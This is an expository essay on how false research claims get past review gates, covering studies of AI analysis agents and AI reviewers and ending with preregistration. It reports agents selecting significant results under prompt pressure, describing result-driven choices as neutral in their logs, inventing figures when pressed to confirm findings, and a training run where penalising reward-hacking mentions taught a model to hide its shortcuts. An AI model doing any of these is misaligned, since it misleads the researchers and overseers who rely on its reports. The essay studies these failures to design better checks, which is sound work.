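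People who want a significant result come up with such wordings themselves. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* reports that product experimenters asked an agent at Meta for a valid reason to leave out a date, and that in a number of sessions the agent itself recommended dropping unfavourable days. Deterministic code computed every number the agent reported, which guards against invented figures, but users could still choose among correct figures after seeing them. A 28-day experiment contains four separate seven-day periods, and testing each at the 5% level gives a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Allowing the periods to overlap makes 22 of them and raises the chance further. The paper gives no rate for the agent's suggestions, so it shows that the problem occurs in ordinary work but not how common it is.

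Miao and colleagues gave each agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, a short paragraph stating a belief, for instance that immigration weakens support for the welfare state or that immigration strengthens it. They told all agents in the same words to analyse the data rigorously, and never asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted its 100 models in ten rounds, with all earlier results in view, and then chose one to report.

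The agents' estimates leaned towards their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Agents with opposing beliefs also disagreed about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Shuffling the immigration data to break any link with attitudes to welfare reduced the gap only from 0.020 to 0.008, so the agents' choices were enough to create a gap.

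The logs show that the two sides had nearly identical results in the first round. An anti-immigration agent treated a small negative estimate as evidence for its view, while a pro-immigration agent with essentially the same estimate attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. Pro-immigration agents also used yearly immigration flows more often, which tended to give positive results. The gap between the two sides widened over the ten rounds, and again when each agent chose its final model.

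An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, and the pass rates were similar for the two sides. Human experts checked 40 reports, and 31 of them were passed by most of their assigned experts. A reviewer who reads only the finished analysis may spot a wrong model, but can't tell that the agent chose it over 99 others because of its result.

Newer models may not show the effect of assigned beliefs. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment with the same prompts. On Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant effects in the direction of their beliefs. On two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agents did.

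Yet GPT-6-Luna was also the least restrained of the four models in the experiment described earlier, in which the models were asked for a compelling finding in data from simulated trials of an employment programme. The data contained no real effects.

| Model | Runs reporting a significant effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

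The trials measured nine outcomes at two times. Reporting the best of 18 independent tests would produce a significant result 60% of the time, so GPT-6-Luna must also have searched across subgroups or model specifications. It did almost as well on data from three real economics studies that the researchers had altered to contain no treatment effect, getting significant results in 97% of runs. But when the researchers ran the agent's programs on fresh simulated data with no effect, between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, close to the nominal 5%, so the individual analyses were sound and the false findings came from choosing among them.

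This prompt invited the agents to explore and asked them to discuss how exploratory their findings were. An agent that does both is not misbehaving. The error comes later, if a gate treats the result as an ordinary p-value.

### Selective estimates and selective verdicts

Alizadeh and colleagues also gave their agents an anti-immigration prior. The agents changed their methods, but their average estimates and conclusions stayed the same. They then told the agents to look for findings that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Codex's conclusions did not reverse in this way.

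An analyst needs a rule for turning many estimates into one conclusion, for example that the hypothesis is supported if four of six estimates are negative and significant. When told to find support, Claude Code tended to leave out its rule rather than adopt a more lenient one. A gate that applied its own rule to all the estimates would have reached much the same answer under either prompt, while one that checked only the conclusions would have accepted nine claims in ten.

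In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the estimates themselves moved, probably in part because the agents had to report a single statistical model out of 100, so any selection affected the reported estimate. Alizadeh and colleagues counted every statistical model that an agent ran. They also used newer language models, which may be harder to steer with a stated belief.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found a similar difference between the effects of beliefs and instructions in nearly 5,000 runs on four older models. Describing a hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible had a modest effect on how often agents declared it supported, while openly encouraging p-hacking had a large effect. Agents given this encouragement supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible, depending on the dataset.

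Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, including code and intermediate output. It rejected 57% of the runs whose prompts encouraged p-hacking and 23% of those with neutral instructions. Access to the transcript evidently helps a reviewer, but the analyses that passed still leaned in the direction of the prompt. Some of the rejected runs had cruder faults, such as reporting results the agent had never computed.

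AI agents can also invent results when they are told to confirm a finding. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Claude Code and Codex correctly recognised that they could not complete certain analyses with the material they had. When prompts pressed them to confirm the published findings, both agents filled the gaps with plausible figures taken from the paper they were supposed to check. A gatekeeper can catch this by running the submitted code.

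### When agents resist

Some agents decline to lead with their most significant result even when the user asks for it. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of minimum wages and employment, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding they could justify. Sonnet 5.5 refused to lead with the result that had the smallest p-value, because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It had still searched, but it disclosed the number of looks, which a gatekeeper needs to interpret the p-value.

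The researchers then tested whether Sonnet 5.5 behaved as it claimed. They reran it many times on random parts of the data and found it no more likely to choose its original analysis when that analysis looked significant. Disguising the dataset, in case the model recognised the famous study, made no real difference. GPT-6-Luna, however, chose its original analysis in 12.6% of reruns where the result looked at least as favourable as before, and in 7.2% of the others. It was also at least twice as likely to choose each employment measure in runs where that measure gave the most significant result.

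Sonnet 5.5 showed restraint on one task but not on another, finding significant effects in 74% of the simulated trials. The wording of the requests may explain part of the difference. Asking for the "most statistically compelling" result is almost an explicit request for misconduct, while saying that a team needs one compelling finding sounds like ordinary research.

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents the role of an auditor whose judgment other people try to influence. Pressure from the client did not make any GPT-6, Opus or Sonnet model more lenient in any trial. An unsupported challenge from the agent's own superior, a partner in the firm, changed the judgments of every model tested. GPT-6 and Opus shifted towards the more conservative estimate, which is usually the safer mistake in an audit, but they did so without new evidence. An agent that resists pressure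 from a party with an obvious interest may still defer to the person who runs the project.

These studies cover social science, business experiments and accounting, so their rates don't transfer directly to claims about a model's internals. But analysts making those claims have similar enough choices that a gatekeeper should not assume a lower rate without measuring it.

### Cost, records and wording

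Gao and Xiao's experiment shows how far the cost of an attempt has fallen. They modelled it on one by Menkveld and colleagues (2024), in which 164 human teams spent an estimated 27 person-years. At $100,000 a year, that is about $16,500 per team. The AI agents cost about $10 each, including two rounds of revision. Fitting one more model costs even less, about 1.6 cents in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. If each model had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, an agent would need 20 models on average to get one, which would cost 32 cents. An agent now needs only an afternoon to exploit every freedom available in an analysis, something Simmons and colleagues had to imagine an analyst doing.

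Agents can also leave much more complete records than people, who rarely write down every model they fit and discard. Miao and colleagues used their agents' logs to estimate the range of results that sound analyses of the immigration data could give, then compared 897 human analyses with that range. Among the significant human results, 40% fell in the most extreme 5% of the range, compared with 17% of the agents' significant results. This suggests that people selected their results more heavily than the agents did. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents had not tried, which could also have made their results extreme.

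A log of what an agent did is more reliable than its explanation of why. In another test on the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes, which its log described as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then chose the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the model on parts of the data, it was about 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result looked favourable. Some developers release only summaries of a model's reasoning, so a comparison made in that reasoning may not appear in any available record.

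Each log also covers only one session, so a submitter who has run ten sessions can hand over the log of the best and withhold the rest. Better software inside the agent cannot prevent this. Meta can audit its users' sessions because it operates the agent they use. A gatekeeper who receives files from outside can't see the submitter's other sessions, and needs either a record that the submitter can't edit or a test that doesn't depend on the record. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) combines a log of the search with a final test on data that the search never used.

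Wording matters more for agents because a user can easily change the prompt and repeat the work. Human researchers have incentives and beliefs too, but nobody can change those with a single sentence. The prompt is therefore part of the method, and Bertran and colleagues argue that authors should disclose it along with their code and data. A gatekeeper who has the prompt can check whether it requested a particular finding and can rerun the analysis with neutral instructions. If Claude Code supports a hypothesis in nine out of ten runs under one prompt and one out of ten under another, the gatekeeper learns more from that disagreement than from either report.

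A gatekeeper can't rule out inflated findings by testing an agent once with a few hostile prompts. GPT-6-Luna ignored an assigned political belief, but a request for something compelling led it to find significant effects in 97 of 99 datasets that contained none. Findings about particular models also date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), cited by Gunsilius and colleagues, found that most published findings about language models weaken or vanish within 15 months. A false positive rate measured on last year's model, or with someone else's prompt, is therefore a poor guide to the claim under review.

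## What revision against reviewer feedback does to acceptance

A rejected author usually learns why the claim failed. The earlier calculation assumed that each rejection raises a false claim's chance of passing by two percentage points, but that figure was invented. Researchers have measured how much scores rise when AI authors revise papers in response to AI reviews, but it is harder to tell how much of the rise comes from better work.

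### Papers about experiments that nobody ran

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference with human and AI authors. They took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and had an AI author write 100 more from the same keywords. Real experiments would have taken too long, so the AI author predicted its results and wrote them up as findings. The AI reviewer was a single language model, DeepSeek-R1, acting as three referees and a chair. It scored each paper from 1 to 10 and accepted those with an average of at least 6. Another model revised the rejected papers using their reviews, and the reviewer scored the new versions, for up to six rounds in all.

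| Round | AI-written papers | Human-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 papers, average score 6.21, 78% accepted | 100 papers, average score 5.94, 49% accepted |
| 2 | 22 revised papers, average up from 5.79 to 6.09 | 35 revised papers, average up from 5.66 to 6.02 |
| 3 | All accepted | Some still rejected |
| 6 | None left | 5% still rejected |

(Only 35 rejected human papers went on to round 2, because the others had no source files available.)

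All the AI-written papers were false as reports of experiments, and all were accepted within three attempts, so the gate's cumulative false acceptance rate reached 100%. The reviews may have contributed little. If every paper had an independent 78% chance of acceptance on each attempt, 99% would pass within three attempts without any revision.

Some of the rise in scores would also have happened anyway. The revised papers were those that had scored low, and an unusually low score from a noisy reviewer tends to be followed by a higher one. Li and colleagues did not resubmit any papers unchanged, which would have measured this effect. They had three other AI models score the AI-written papers before and after the first revision. The original reviewer's average rose by 0.30, while two of the other models' averages rose by 0.10 and 0.19 and the third did not change. Each of these three models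 gave the unrevised papers an average above 6.

Two of the researchers examined 117 objections that appeared in the first review but not in the second, to check whether the revisions had dealt with them. They agreed that the text had improved on 81, but did not both see an improvement on the other 36. Li and colleagues report improvement on 81 of 174 issues that an author could fix by editing, or 47%, but the counts in their appendix give 194 such issues, which would make it 42%.

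Better phrasing alone raised scores. When a language model polished 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing their content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a large part of the gain human-written papers made from a full revision.

The scores of the human papers that never passed barely changed, averaging 5.49 originally and 5.61 after five revisions. ICLR's human reviewers had given these papers middling scores, and the conference had accepted one of them. Low-scoring human papers were disproportionately about bias, risk, attacks and limitations, and abstracts with more negative words tended to score lower. An author who revises to please a reviewer that scores this way has a reason to cut the discussion of limitations, which is often what a safety team most needs to read.

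Li and colleagues also asked 13 people to compare 15 pairs of papers on the same topics. The raters preferred the human paper in 57% of judgments and the AI paper in 33%. The study used the pairs in which the AI reviewer had most strongly preferred the AI-written paper, so these results don't show how often the AI reviewer was wrong overall. Six of the raters had no reviewing experience, and three had co-written the study. In an earlier test the AI reviewer had matched 74% of ICLR's decisions, but that test left out papers with middling official scores, which are the hardest to judge.

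### Revision with real experiments

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, gave an AI agent 25 rejected and 5 borderline ICLR papers, along with their code, to improve over five rounds. The agent could edit the code, run new experiments and rewrite the text, and the five rounds cost about $65 per paper. Each time, the AI reviewer saw only the latest version, without earlier drafts or scores.

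The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or weak evidence, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. Part of this gap comes from the agent's instructions, which were to keep the paper's central contribution and leave unresolved any objection that would require replacing it. The reviewer also had good grounds for maintaining its novelty objections. Fourteen of those that remained in the last round cited earlier work, and Vats and colleagues confirmed that all 23 cited papers existed and supported the objections. In a separate sample of 500 rejected ICLR papers, an AI model attributed 48% of rejections to execution alone, so this kind of revision might get at most about half of those papers accepted.

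The reviewer's average score was 5.37 for the original papers and 6.53 for the best version of each, but picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the gain. Vats and colleagues list every score for ten of the papers, and these average 5.3 for the original, 6.6 for the best version and 5.8 for the last. One paper scored 7 at first, and its revisions scored 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7. All ten reached 6 at some point, so a gate that accepts the first version to reach 6 would have accepted them all, although only seven scored 6 or above in the last round.

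Two comparisons nevertheless suggest real improvement. In one, the agent received the same instruction to criticise its own work in every round instead of a review, and its papers improved much less, although the reviewer scored just as many versions. In the other, Stanford Reviewer, a separate AI system whose comments the agent never saw, also gave later versions higher scores, with its average rising from 5.50 to 6.15 for the best versions. That gain of 0.65 is smaller than the 1.16 from the reviewer that guided the work, so some of the larger gain may reflect that reviewer's particular preferences. No person rated the revised papers, and two AI reviewers may well give high scores to the same kind of prose.

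### Repair and persuasion

A revision is a *repair* if it changes something the claim's truth depends on, whether the evidence, the system or the claim itself. It is *persuasion* if it only makes the reviewer more likely to accept. Authors can persuade without meaning to deceive, because rewording a paragraph until the reviewer stops objecting feels much like answering the objection.

The first objection in this table comes from a review in *AppliedScientist*, and the others are invented.

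| Objection | Repair | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| A detector's perfect score comes from only 15 test items | Test it on several hundred items | Describe the 15 items as carefully chosen |
| Deceptive transcripts in the test set are longer than honest ones | Test again on transcripts of equal length | Argue that length is unlikely to matter |
| The evaluators made little effort to bring out a dangerous capability | Repeat the evaluation with better tools and more time | Describe the original effort at greater length |
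| The claim is broader than the evidence | Narrow the claim everywhere it appears | Add a caveat near the end and keep the title |

Adding detail fixes a paper if the reader couldn't tell what the author had done, but if the author hadn't done enough, it only makes the paper more persuasive.

A gatekeeper can first list what changed in the data, code, system and claim. If only the wording changed, and the objection was not about clarity, a higher score comes from persuasion or noise. A reviewer who did not write the original comments can then score the old and new versions without knowing which is which. The difference between the old version's first and second scores shows how much scores move by chance.

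The best check uses something that neither the author nor the reviewer has seen. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) used hidden tests for short Python programs written by an AI model. Dong added a sentence telling an AI auditor to look for behaviour that the visible tests did not cover, and the auditor then objected to 25 of 56 defective programs instead of 10. But after one round of revision, the extra sentence had raised the pass rate on the hidden tests by only 5.4 percentage points (95% interval −0.9 to 12.1), so it may not have improved the programs at all.

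In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the agent mentioned earlier clearly repaired its draft. The draft had presented evidence that features computed from satellite images helped to match similar wetlands, but the reviewer pointed out that shuffled features had produced changes just as large in the agent's own control tests. The agent gave up this main result, which it probably would not have done if it had been revising only to persuade.

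### Fabricated results that look consistent

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had one AI model write papers with invented data and three others review them. It set one acceptance threshold so that the reviewers would accept real ICLR submissions at about the conference's own rate of 32%. At this threshold, they accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the author model presented them. At a slightly lower threshold, the highest rate was 82%. Each paper had only one attempt, and the author model never saw a review. If repeated attempts were independent, more than two-thirds of fabricated papers would pass within three attempts, even at the lowest rate of 32%.

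The reviewers often noticed a problem and gave a good score anyway. The model o3 raised integrity concerns most often, but still gave an accepting score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. When Jiang and colleagues told the reviewers to look for fabrication as well, the share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a flagged paper should pass only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag.

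Those reviewers were models from 2025 and saw only the papers. Dong's AI auditor was newer and also had the code. Dong built 74 short reports of results from working scientific programs and made a faulty version of each. In 49 of the faulty versions, the report, the results file and the log did not all agree, and automatic consistency checks caught every one. In the other 25, the same wrong result appeared in all three places, and the checks caught none. The auditor flagged 23 of these 25, usually by working out from the code what the answer should have been. It also flagged 12 of the 74 clean reports, and eight of those flags pointed to real mistakes in how Dong had built them.

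Consistency checks are particularly weak when authors can resubmit. An author learns from a failed check which numbers disagree, and can make them agree without finding out which is right. Rerunning the program and comparing its output with the report avoids this problem. In Dong's study, this method missed only four faults, all involving outputs close to zero.

### Asking for another reading

A reviewer can also reach different verdicts on the same work. Dong had his auditor read each program eight times and counted how many programs it flagged at least once.

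| Programs | Flagged after one reading | Flagged after eight readings |
|---|---|---|
| General code, defective | 10.7% | 30.0% |
| General code, correct | about 4.5% | 16.0% |
| Scientific code, defective | 61.7% | 72.8% |
| Scientific code, correct | 19.8% | 36.0% |

(The 4.5% is worked back from other figures that Dong gives.)

The general programs had all passed their visible tests, so any remaining defects were hard to find. One reading that finds no defects multiplies the odds that such a program is correct by only 1.07, and eight such readings multiply them by 1.2. For scientific code, a reading that finds no defects is stronger evidence of correctness, although some programs that Dong had to count as defective may be correct, because the benchmark's tests contain errors.

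Dong flagged a program if at least one of eight readings produced an objection. If an author can resubmit until the auditor approves, the rule is reversed, and one approval in eight is enough to pass. For scientific code, the reversed rule would give roughly the following results.

| Rule for acceptance | Defective programs accepted | Correct programs accepted | Factor by which a pass multiplies the odds of correctness |
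|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, which must approve | 38% | 80% | 2.1 |
| Eight readings, all must approve | 27% | 64% | 2.4 |
| Eight readings, one approval is enough | about 50% | about 93% | 1.9 |

The last row is an estimate, because Dong does not report how many programs the auditor rejected all eight times. Like the earlier calculation for noisy reviewers, it uses Beta distributions, here fitted to the figures for one and eight readings. Resubmission also helps correct programs get accepted, but if only the latest verdict counts, half of the defective programs eventually get through. A gatekeeper who grants a second reading should keep the first verdict and base the decision on both.

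Another auditor in the study was less noisy. It ran at temperature 0, which removes most of a model's randomness. Its verdicts varied on only 3 of 110 defective programs across eight readings, so resubmitting unchanged work to it would rarely succeed.

The description that accompanies a piece of work can affect the verdict as much as another reading. Dong's auditor first saw scientific programs with a description of the whole research problem, although each program was meant to carry out only one step of it. When Dong rewrote the description to fit that step and left the programs unchanged, the share flagged in eight readings fell from 69% to 36% for correct programs and from 88% to 73% for defective ones. The second description was fairer, but an author who controls the description could also use it to get defective work accepted. The gatekeeper should therefore write the description, or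 at least check it against what the author was supposed to deliver.

### Review until approval

Dong's own reports also went through repeated review. An AI research agent ran his studies and wrote them up, and a model from another company reviewed each report with access to the raw records. Nine reports needed 3 to 21 rounds before the reviewer approved them. In every case, the reviewer still found substantive problems in the second-to-last round.

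Some of the revisions corrected real errors. One review found that the agent had wrongly left out a program, and the main result fell from 29.0 to 28.1 percentage points. In most later rounds, however, the reviewer objected to changes the agent had made to satisfy the previous round. Dong concludes that "a fix written to satisfy a reviewer is itself an unreviewed claim." A gate that rechecks only the old objections will miss errors that the fixes introduce.

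The reviewer could still find problems in a report it had approved. Dong resubmitted one report that had passed in its sixth round, with a new prompt and no changes to the text, and the reviewer found six more substantive problems, including a count given as 71 where the data showed 67. Every reviewer and automatic check also missed that the auditor in one study had read the wrong program 384 times. The agent discovered this only while looking through a sheet of examples. The reviewer was not tested with planted errors, so the number of other mistakes it missed is unknown.

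Dong's reports changed between rounds, so the number of rounds is weak evidence of whether their claims are true. A reader of the report that passed in round 21 needs to know the earlier objections and how the agent answered them.

### Penalising a visible sign

The same problem arises when a developer changes a model instead of a paper. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) involving reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

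During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably taught the model to mention shortcuts less often without teaching it to take fewer of them.

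A release gate that checked only for such mentions would have recorded a large improvement, because training had suppressed the sign it was measuring. Similarly, a reviewer who marks down papers for admitting limitations will eventually receive papers that admit fewer. A developer who submits a model's reasoning as evidence of safety should therefore disclose whether any part of training rewarded or penalised that reasoning. The gatekeeper should also examine the solutions for shortcuts.

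## Fixing the claim and the test before the evidence exists

Reanalysis and revision let false claims through because submitters decide what to try next after seeing what failed. They lose this advantage if they must commit to a claim and a test before any results exist. In preregistration, researchers deposit a dated plan in a registry. In a registered report, a journal also reviews that plan.

### The registered report procedure

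The authors first submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis. Reviewers consider whether the question is worth asking and whether the methods could answer it, and they can ask for changes while these are still easy to make. If the plan satisfies them, the editor grants *in-principle acceptance*, a promise to publish the study whatever it finds, as long as the authors follow the plan. The authors then collect the data and run the planned analysis. In a second review, the reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan, but they cannot reject the paper because the result is disappointing.

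A journal that follows this procedure decides only whether to accept the study. A gate has to decide whether to accept the claim, so its plan also needs a rule for which results count as a pass. For example, the agent with the deception probe could have registered layer 12, a named set of 100 transcripts and a passing score of 59. Its score of 54 would then have been a final fail for that claim, and moving the probe to another layer would have required a new plan.

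The procedure prevents most repetition after a result is known. The authors can't extend the sample after a near miss, because the plan fixes its size or the schedule of interim analyses. They also can't replace the planned analysis with another one. Once the journal has promised to publish, they have no reason to look for a more lenient reviewer.

Authors may still revise and resubmit the plan as often as they like. This is mostly harmless, since no results exist to guide the revisions, but it can make the test easier to pass. A developer might keep resubmitting until tired reviewers approve a small, low-effort evaluation that would miss a dangerous capability. Reviewers of a safety plan should therefore ask how often the proposed test would pass an unsafe system.

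The procedure also does not stop a laboratory from running several studies. A laboratory that registers five independent studies of the same false claim, each tested at the 5% level, has a 23% chance of at least one success. If all five are registered reports, readers will also see the four failures unless the laboratory withdraws those papers. Ordinary preregistration gives less protection because nobody has promised to publish the failures. Thomas and colleagues point to two partial safeguards. The registry AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework (OSF) makes plans public after an embargo. A gatekeeper can search for related registrations and count each withdrawn or unreported study as an attempt.

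### Do registered studies report fewer successes?

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. Results for the first hypothesis were positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some registered reports were direct replications, whose authors may have doubted the original finding, but excluding these raised their share of positive results only to 50%, according to the paper's preprint.

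A success rate of 96% is hard to explain without selection. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, studies with 80% power would have supported only 80% of them. With the same power and a 5% threshold, we would expect a rate of 44% if about half the hypotheses were true.

Besides p-hacking, the gap reflects failed studies that never appeared as ordinary papers, and authors may choose the registered format for riskier hypotheses. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both, but they did not test this explanation directly.

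The contrast is even larger in medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were registered before publication, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 (8%) of the 25 trials published in 2000 or later did, and all 25 were registered before publication.

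Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If their investigators had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, and none of the twelve was among the two successes, 14 of the 25 trials (56%) would have counted as positive, almost the same as the earlier rate.

But Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop, since much else changed around 2000. They found no change in the use of placebos and doubt that industry funding explains the drop. Better routine care may have left less room for new treatments to improve outcomes, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials.

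Earlier trials also more often measured outcomes such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, but this does not explain the drop. Among trials whose listed main outcome was death or a clinical event such as a stroke, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

A bigger weakness is the timing of registration. The registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, after 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding. Registration still came before publication, but for most of these trials it probably came after the work had begun.

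Registration does less when the plan is vague. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. The results of preregistered trials were distributed much like those of other trials. Only preregistered trials with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking, and many registrations had no plan or too little detail to constrain the researchers. In psychology, the evidence on ordinary preregistration is mixed, and some of the more favourable comparisons included registered reports. A gatekeeper should therefore give no credit for a registration until someone has checked that it determines the analysis.

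### What an AI experiment has to fix

An experiment on a language model has more adjustable parts than most experiments on people, and it costs far less to repeat. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) illustrates this with anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers into 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. The results ranged from below zero to above one on an index where zero means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could have picked versions that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

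A plan has to give the exact model version, because "GPT-4" covers several and researchers could otherwise choose among them after seeing the results. Providers can also change a model without changing its name, so the plan should include the access dates. It should quote every prompt in full, since small changes in wording or layout can alter the answers. It should also list the sampling settings, such as temperature and maximum answer length. If another model scores the answers, the plan should give the same details for that model.

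Exclusion rules can decide the result. Suppose a language model labels 100 transcripts as deceptive or honest, gets 54 right and 36 wrong, and refuses to label the other 10. Its accuracy is 54% if refusals count as errors and 60% if the analyst drops them. An analyst who chooses after seeing both figures has had two attempts at passing the gate. Asking the model again after each refusal adds more attempts, so the plan should limit the number of retries. The plan also needs a stopping rule that fixes the number of runs per condition.

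Robustness checks also need to be fixed in advance. Vaccaro compares a study that commits to three models and reports all three with one that tests six and reports the three that worked. The two reports may look identical. But suppose each model has an independent 20% chance of showing an effect that isn't real. Three models named in advance will all show it 0.8% of the time, while at least three out of six will show it 9.9% of the time.

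Researchers still need to try things out before they commit to a plan. Under Vaccaro's template, they can do this but should report how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Later stages can also depend on earlier results if the plan states how. For example, researchers may commit to using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

Few AI researchers work this way now. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, noted that AI publication venues did not require preregistration, and that workshops on it at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had drawn few submissions. Ordinary reports are often too incomplete to compare with a plan. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at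 least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as a sampling or prompt setting. Gatekeepers who want these details will therefore have to require them.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. If the data are a language model's answers, a researcher can generate them privately, find the prompt that gives the desired result, and then register that prompt as though it were untested. The date on the plan would be accurate, but it would not show that the plan was written before the results were known.

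Thomas and colleagues propose testing on a future model. The researcher finalizes the procedure using current models, registers it with a precise description of which future models are eligible, and runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards. This prevents the researcher from tuning prompts on the test model before registration, because they cannot yet use it.

The researchers tested the idea on two tasks in which any finding would be false. In one, a language model classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as AI-written or not, although no suitable AI was widely available then. In the other, it judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. Calorie records for the full dataset showed that the second day was lower half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a false finding if the model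 labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

| Task | False findings | Disappeared on the next model | Persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 6 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 12 (27%) |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and Grok 4.20 came out six days later. Seven combinations had produced a false finding on the preceding model, and six of these failed on Grok 4.20.

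The share of successful combinations that worked again on the next model means little unless it is compared with how often any combination succeeds. In the food-diary task, 24% of all valid results met the threshold, and a combination that had worked on the previous model was hardly more likely than any other to work on the next. Waiting for the next model had therefore made the search almost useless. For the peer reviews, 12% of all results met the threshold, compared with 26% for combinations that had just succeeded, so searching still helped.

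The threshold was lenient. A model that guessed would have about a 31% chance of choosing the second day at least 53 times in 100. A conventional 5% test requires 59, the same as for the deception probe. Only two food-diary results reached 59%, and neither combination did so on the next model. The experiment therefore shows that tuned prompts often stop working, but it gives little information about whether strong false findings would pass a strict gate. It also covers only two tasks, each with two possible answers.

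A researcher could still register many combinations in private and report the one that worked. Someone who had secretly registered all 11 combinations would have had a false finding to report on four of the six models released after the registration. Simply postponing a study until a newer model arrives does not help, because the researcher can then search on that model.

Predicting which company will release the next model might also help a submitter choose a prompt. But the protocol still blocked at least half of the false findings when the researchers considered each company's models separately, and at least 60% when they assumed that a submitter would register the most promising combination. Staff at an AI company may be able to use a model before its release, so the gatekeeper should exclude any model the submitter has early access to.

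The drawbacks are modest. A researcher who registered on a random day during the period studied would have waited a median of about ten days for an eligible model. When Thomas and colleagues created a real difference between the days in the food-diary data, a test on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat measurement on the same model.

The method suits studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label transcripts. It does not suit a claim about layer 20 of an existing model, because a new model would have a different layer 20. Testing that claim requires data the submitter has not seen.

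### A preregistered safety evaluation

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a preregistered study of whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools or divides its work into steps. Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks for bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers.

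The plan fixed a margin of two percentage points in either direction. If the 90% confidence interval for the change in score lay entirely inside the margin, the scaffold would count as equivalent to asking the model directly. A gate for safety claims needs this kind of rule because a nonsignificant difference is not enough to show equivalence.

| Scaffold | Change in share of safe answers | Within two points? |
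|---|---|---|
| The model reasons step by step and can call tools | −0.8 points | Yes |
| A second copy criticises the first answer | −0.8 points | Yes |
| Copies answer separate parts of the question | −7.3 points | No |

The first two changes were statistically significant but small enough to pass. Without a fixed margin, a submitter could have called the same result harmful or harmless. Both intervals extended beyond a loss of one point, so neither scaffold would have passed with a one-point margin.

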